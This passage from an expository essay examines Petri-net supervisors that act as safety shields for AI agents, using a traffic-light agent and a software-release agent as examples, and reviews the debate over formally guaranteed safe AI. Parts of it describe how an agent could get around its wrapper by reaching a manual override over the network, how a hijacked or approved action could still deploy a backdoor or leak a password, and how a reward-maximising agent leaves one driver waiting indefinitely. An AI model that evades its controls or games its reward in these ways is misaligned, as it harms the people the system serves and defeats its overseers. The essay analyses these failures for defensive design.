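The proof is by induction. By A1, the initial marking M₀ describes the initial state x₀. By A4, each later step is an admitted action, an observed event or an internal step, and by A2 the marking still describes the system after each one. The supervisor is safe on the net, so the net never reaches a forbidden marking. By A3, the system is therefore always in a safe state.

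A2 requires a correct list of actions, and it also requires each admitted action to take effect together with its firing, with no external event in between. For example, if an incident freezes software releases in the half second between the check and the deployment, the marking that the program checked is already out of date.

The guarantee also depends on the designer correctly labeling which events the program can refuse. In the first version of Gu and Zhu's release agent, the supervisor had to refuse every rollout, because a rollout goes live by itself once it has started. If the designer wrongly labels this completion as something the program can refuse, the computation keeps 28 of the 30 markings and lets the agent deploy, but the deployment infrastructure would finish the rollout even if the program refused it.

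The theorem guarantees only that safety properties carry over from the net to the real system. A2 requires every step of the real system to have a counterpart in the net, but the net may permit a step that the real system cannot take. In the junction's net, for example, the west–east light can always become green again, but at the real junction a broken relay can keep it red permanently. This violates none of the four assumptions as long as every marking still describes the lights correctly.

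Each condition can fail at the junction:

| Condition | An example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The net has the property | Safe starts with two tokens |
| A1 | the wrapper restarts in M₀ while a light is green |
| A2 | an electrician has connected RtoG(*we*) to the lamps of another group |
| A3 | one group turns green while cars from the last are still crossing |
| A4(a) | the agent sends a command straight to the signal hardware |
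| A4(b) | a police officer changes the lights by hand and the wrapper receives no report |

In the first row, the proof itself fails. In all the others, the invariants still hold in the net, but cars may collide.

### Cars that are still crossing

The net of Sachweh and colleagues guarantees that two groups are never green together. It doesn't guarantee that cars never collide or that cars from two groups are never in the junction together. RtoG(*we*) may fire in the step after GtoR(*sn*), while a north–south car that entered just before the light changed is still in the junction. The net allows the marking "only *we* green", which describes the lights correctly, but the situation is dangerous, so A3 fails.

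To repair this, the designer adds a place called Clearing, which starts empty, and changes the net as follows:

- GtoR takes the token from the group's Green place and puts one in its Red place, as before. It puts the other token in Clearing instead of Safe.
- A new transition, "cleared", moves the token from Clearing to Safe. It may fire no earlier than d seconds after it becomes enabled. The wrapper's clock fires it, and the agent has no action for it.

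Each transition moves one token between two of the places Safe, Clearing and Green, so the earlier invariant only gains a term:

Safe + Clearing + Green₁ + Green₂ + Green₃ + Green₄ = 1.

At most one group is green, as before, and there is now a guaranteed gap between green phases. If a green phase ends at time T, the only token in this sum is then in Clearing, and every RtoG transition requires it to be in Safe. The token cannot reach Safe before T + d, so no group turns green before then. While the agent waits, the only action its mask allows is to leave the lights unchanged.

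This second result requires both the place and the delay. Without the delay, "cleared" could fire immediately, and verification would show only that a clearing step comes between two green phases, even if that step takes no time.

The result still covers only the lights. To extend it to cars, the designer has to assume that no car enters on red and that every car already inside when the light turns red leaves in less than d seconds. The last north–south car then leaves before T + d, and the first west–east car enters no earlier than T + d, so cars from two groups are never in the junction together.

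The value of d has to be based on measurements of how people cross, because no calculation on the net can settle which cases the city should allow for. Suppose a vehicle must travel 24 metres to get clear. A car at 8 metres per second needs three seconds, so d = 4 is enough. A cyclist at 4 metres per second needs six seconds, so d = 4 is too short. If a truck breaks down halfway across, no value of d is long enough.

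The right value can also change with the weather. The University of York gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated under certain visibility and sensor conditions, which must keep checking on the road that those conditions still hold. The junction could similarly use a detector, so that "cleared" requires both the delay and a report that the junction is empty. Traffic stops if the detector wrongly reports a car, and only the delay protects against a car it misses.

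Even with a perfect detector, one car can run into the back of another in its own group, and a driver can ignore a red light. Sachweh and colleagues write that with a verified net their agent can "act without any further safety-relevant constraints". That is reasonable for a simulation whose only rule concerns green lights, but a city would need to add at least the clearance time.

### A dark lamp and a manual override

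Suppose the red lamp for north–south traffic burns out while the west–east light is green. The place Red *sn* still holds its token, because no transition has fired. North–south drivers see a dark signal, and some may drive on.

This violates A4(b), since the net doesn't model the event that happened. The designer can add an uncontrollable transition for the fault. If the designer then forgets to forbid the marking in which one group's signal is dark and another group is green, A3 fails instead. If the designer does forbid it, the supervisor has to be even stricter than with the emergency receiver. Another group's red lamp could fail during any green phase, so the only safe supervisor never lets any light turn green.

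The city could install two red lamps in each signal. When one fails, the wrapper turns all the lights red and calls a technician. The danger then arises only if the second lamp fails before the wrapper reacts. This is very unlikely but possible, so the computation still forbids every green light. To get a useful guarantee, the designer has to assume that the two lamps never fail that close together.

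Engineers can estimate how reasonable that is. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the standard calculation for redundant parts, which multiplies the probabilities of independent failures. If each lamp has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in 100 million. The calculation is wrong if a single event, such as a power cut or a lightning strike, would put out both lamps.

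A manual override is easier to handle because somebody causes it deliberately. When a police officer takes over the lights with a switch in the control cabinet, the switch can also send a signal to the wrapper, which then refuses all the agent's actions. When the officer switches back, the wrapper waits until the junction is clear and then restarts from all red, as it does after any other mismatch. The officer can still turn two crossing lights green, so the guarantee can only be that two groups are never green together *while the override is off*.

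If the agent itself can reach the override, for example through a maintenance page on the same network, A4(a) fails as well. An agent that can only pick from nine numbered actions would never find such a page, but one that can write its own network requests might.

### Harm within permitted actions

Suppose now that all the conditions hold and nothing breaks. An agent can still do harm without taking a single forbidden action.

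An allowed action can still do harm through its arguments, the details that come with it. Gu and Zhu's net can require approval for a deployment, but neither the net nor the supervisor can detect a backdoor in the approved patch. An agent that is allowed to send email can put a stolen password in a message, or send an honest message to a recipient chosen by an attacker. A human may also approve something malicious, in which case the token is genuine and the deployment goes ahead. Gu and Zhu place all of these outside their guarantee. They leave the arguments to a separate check, which they do not analyse, and to process steps such as tests and human review.

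A net can restrict some of an action's arguments. If the traffic agent could choose the length of each green phase, a coloured net could block anything above 90 seconds. This works because the designer can write down the acceptable values in advance, which nobody can do for patches.

Harm can also build up over several actions that are each acceptable on their own. Dantas and colleagues report that the guarantees of run-time monitors for language-model agents cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. A net handles order and quantity better, because its marking records what has already happened. It still misses any dangerous combination that its designer did not think of.

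According to Gu and Zhu, the net limits a hijacked language model to the actions permitted at the current marking, but it does not prevent an attacker from hijacking the model. This limit is very useful if the permitted actions are few and low-risk.

The reward can also lead the agent to cause harm through legal actions. Suppose the traffic agent earns one point for each car that leaves the junction. The north–south queues never empty, and one car leaves from each of the two lanes at every step that ends with their light green. A single car is waiting to turn left from the south. To let it through, the agent has to end the north–south phase, turn the left-turn group green, turn it red again and restore the north–south green. Three cars leave during these four steps, compared with eight if the agent leaves the lights alone. As long as the queues last, the best policy is to keep the left-turning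 driver waiting. The clearance place makes the sequence longer, so letting the driver through loses even more reward.

Sachweh and colleagues' best agents had rewards based on waiting times, which give an agent a reason to serve every lane but do not guarantee that it will. Their main measure would also be poor at detecting a neglected lane, because it adds up the waiting times only of cars that have crossed, so a driver who never gets a green light adds nothing to it. To ensure that no driver waits forever, the designer needs a deadline in the net and a wrapper that can force a change of lights.

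### Bad outcomes that are only probable

A plain Petri net has no probabilities, so a proof about it cannot show that accidents are rare. If one driver in 10,000 enters on red, the assumption that no driver does so is false, and the theorem about cars no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to turn such doubts into a number. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

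(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the junction changes from one group to another once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and the clearance assumption fails at one change in a million. The formula then gives 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰, or about 59%, so the proof supports only a 59% chance that cars from two groups never meet in the junction during the year. The real chance should be higher, because a late car is often harmless if the next driver is slow to start. Estimating ε and the share of failures that do harm requires observing traffic, because neither can be derived from the net.

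### A wrong specification

A net can match the real system perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the designer of the junction's net misreads the road plan and puts the left turn from the north in the same group as the traffic going straight from the south. Every invariant still holds and no two groups are ever green together, but whenever that group is green, its two streams of cars cross each other's path.

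No verification program can find this mistake, because the net contains no geometry. A road engineer with the plan could find it in a minute. The designer of a shield could make the same mistake in the shield's safety property or abstraction.

The right rule is harder to write for some tasks than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that covers everything humans might want in every context). The junction's rule fits level 3, hand-written rules for limited properties. They describe writing such rules as routine in automatic control, such as rules that keep a robot from colliding with things. They also acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalize for a chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

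Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behavior through software, data and rules has fundamental as well as practical limits. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. This result alone should not worry the designer of a small net, because reachability questions are at least as hard in the worst case, and existing tools answer most of them. But nobody knows which formula to check for "harmful advice".

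### The dispute over guarantees relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The junction is a small example, in which the net and the assumptions about drivers are the world model, the forbidden markings are the specification, and the calculation with invariants is the verification.

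They mainly argue that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. A self-driving car may complete a million miles without an accident, but that record becomes less relevant if other drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. They compare AI with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof, since engineers achieved most of this improvement with calculations, safety margins and inspections.

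Andrew Dickson gives the most detailed reply in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of losing a Mars mission. Companies have also spent a great deal on self-driving cars without a proof that the cars will not crash.

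His second argument is that a model would have to simulate the human body to prove that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The model would also need measurements of a particular body to start from, and nobody can collect them in enough detail.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone now has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time listing the possible threats directly. He still wants verification as one method among several, but he objects to researchers who claim too much for it.

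Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. Dickson writes as if the advocates mostly wanted proofs of a 0% failure rate, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. A reader's comment on Dickson's essay argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. Dickson does have a basis for addressing the stronger claim, though, because Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to limit the risk of harmful uses in general.

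To the charge that the world is too complex, Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- For people, the model can allow a whole set of possible behaviors and require safety under each of them.
- An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must live in a world that is predictable enough to model.
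- Every other approach to safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit.

The last answer is the best one. The clearance time d was an assumption at the junction before anyone wrote it down, and once it was written down, the city knew what to measure. The second answer is weaker because the designer has to rule out some behaviors to prove anything useful, and in an open setting it's hard to know which ones are safe to rule out. At the junction, if the model allows drivers to do anything, including running a red light at any moment, no way of controlling the lights can keep the streams apart. The third answer is weaker still, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not cover every plan, as a safety proof requires.

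Steve Omohundro, another advocate, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He wants to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the computers that AI runs on. An untrusted AI could propose a design together with a proof, which a simple trusted program would then check. Another participant agreed that a proof about a program's own behavior is realistic, such as a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a proof that the program harms nothing else would need a description of everything else. For example, nobody can even write down the requirement that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that sets off an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

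This distinction separates the tasks fairly well:

| Requirement | What the model has to cover | Whose case is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups are never green together | commands, lamps and overrides | the advocates' |
| Deployments never exceed approvals | the record of approvals and every route to a deployment | the advocates' |
| Cars from two groups are never in the junction together | also how fast and how obediently people drive | it depends on the evidence about drivers |
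| A DNA synthesizer never makes a listed sequence | the machine and the list | the advocates' |
| A new DNA sequence never harms anyone | human biology | the critics' |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | what its users will do and what happens to them | the critics' |

The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has since moved towards the more limited tasks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, for which it had planned to award £18 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a sharper focus since May 2026 on tools and cybersecurity, and lists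 secure software and hardware, energy grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible demonstration areas. Most of these areas have records, equipment and procedures that people can write down, and the list doesn't include the effects of a chatbot's advice. The change of strategy doesn't prove that the general version is impossible.
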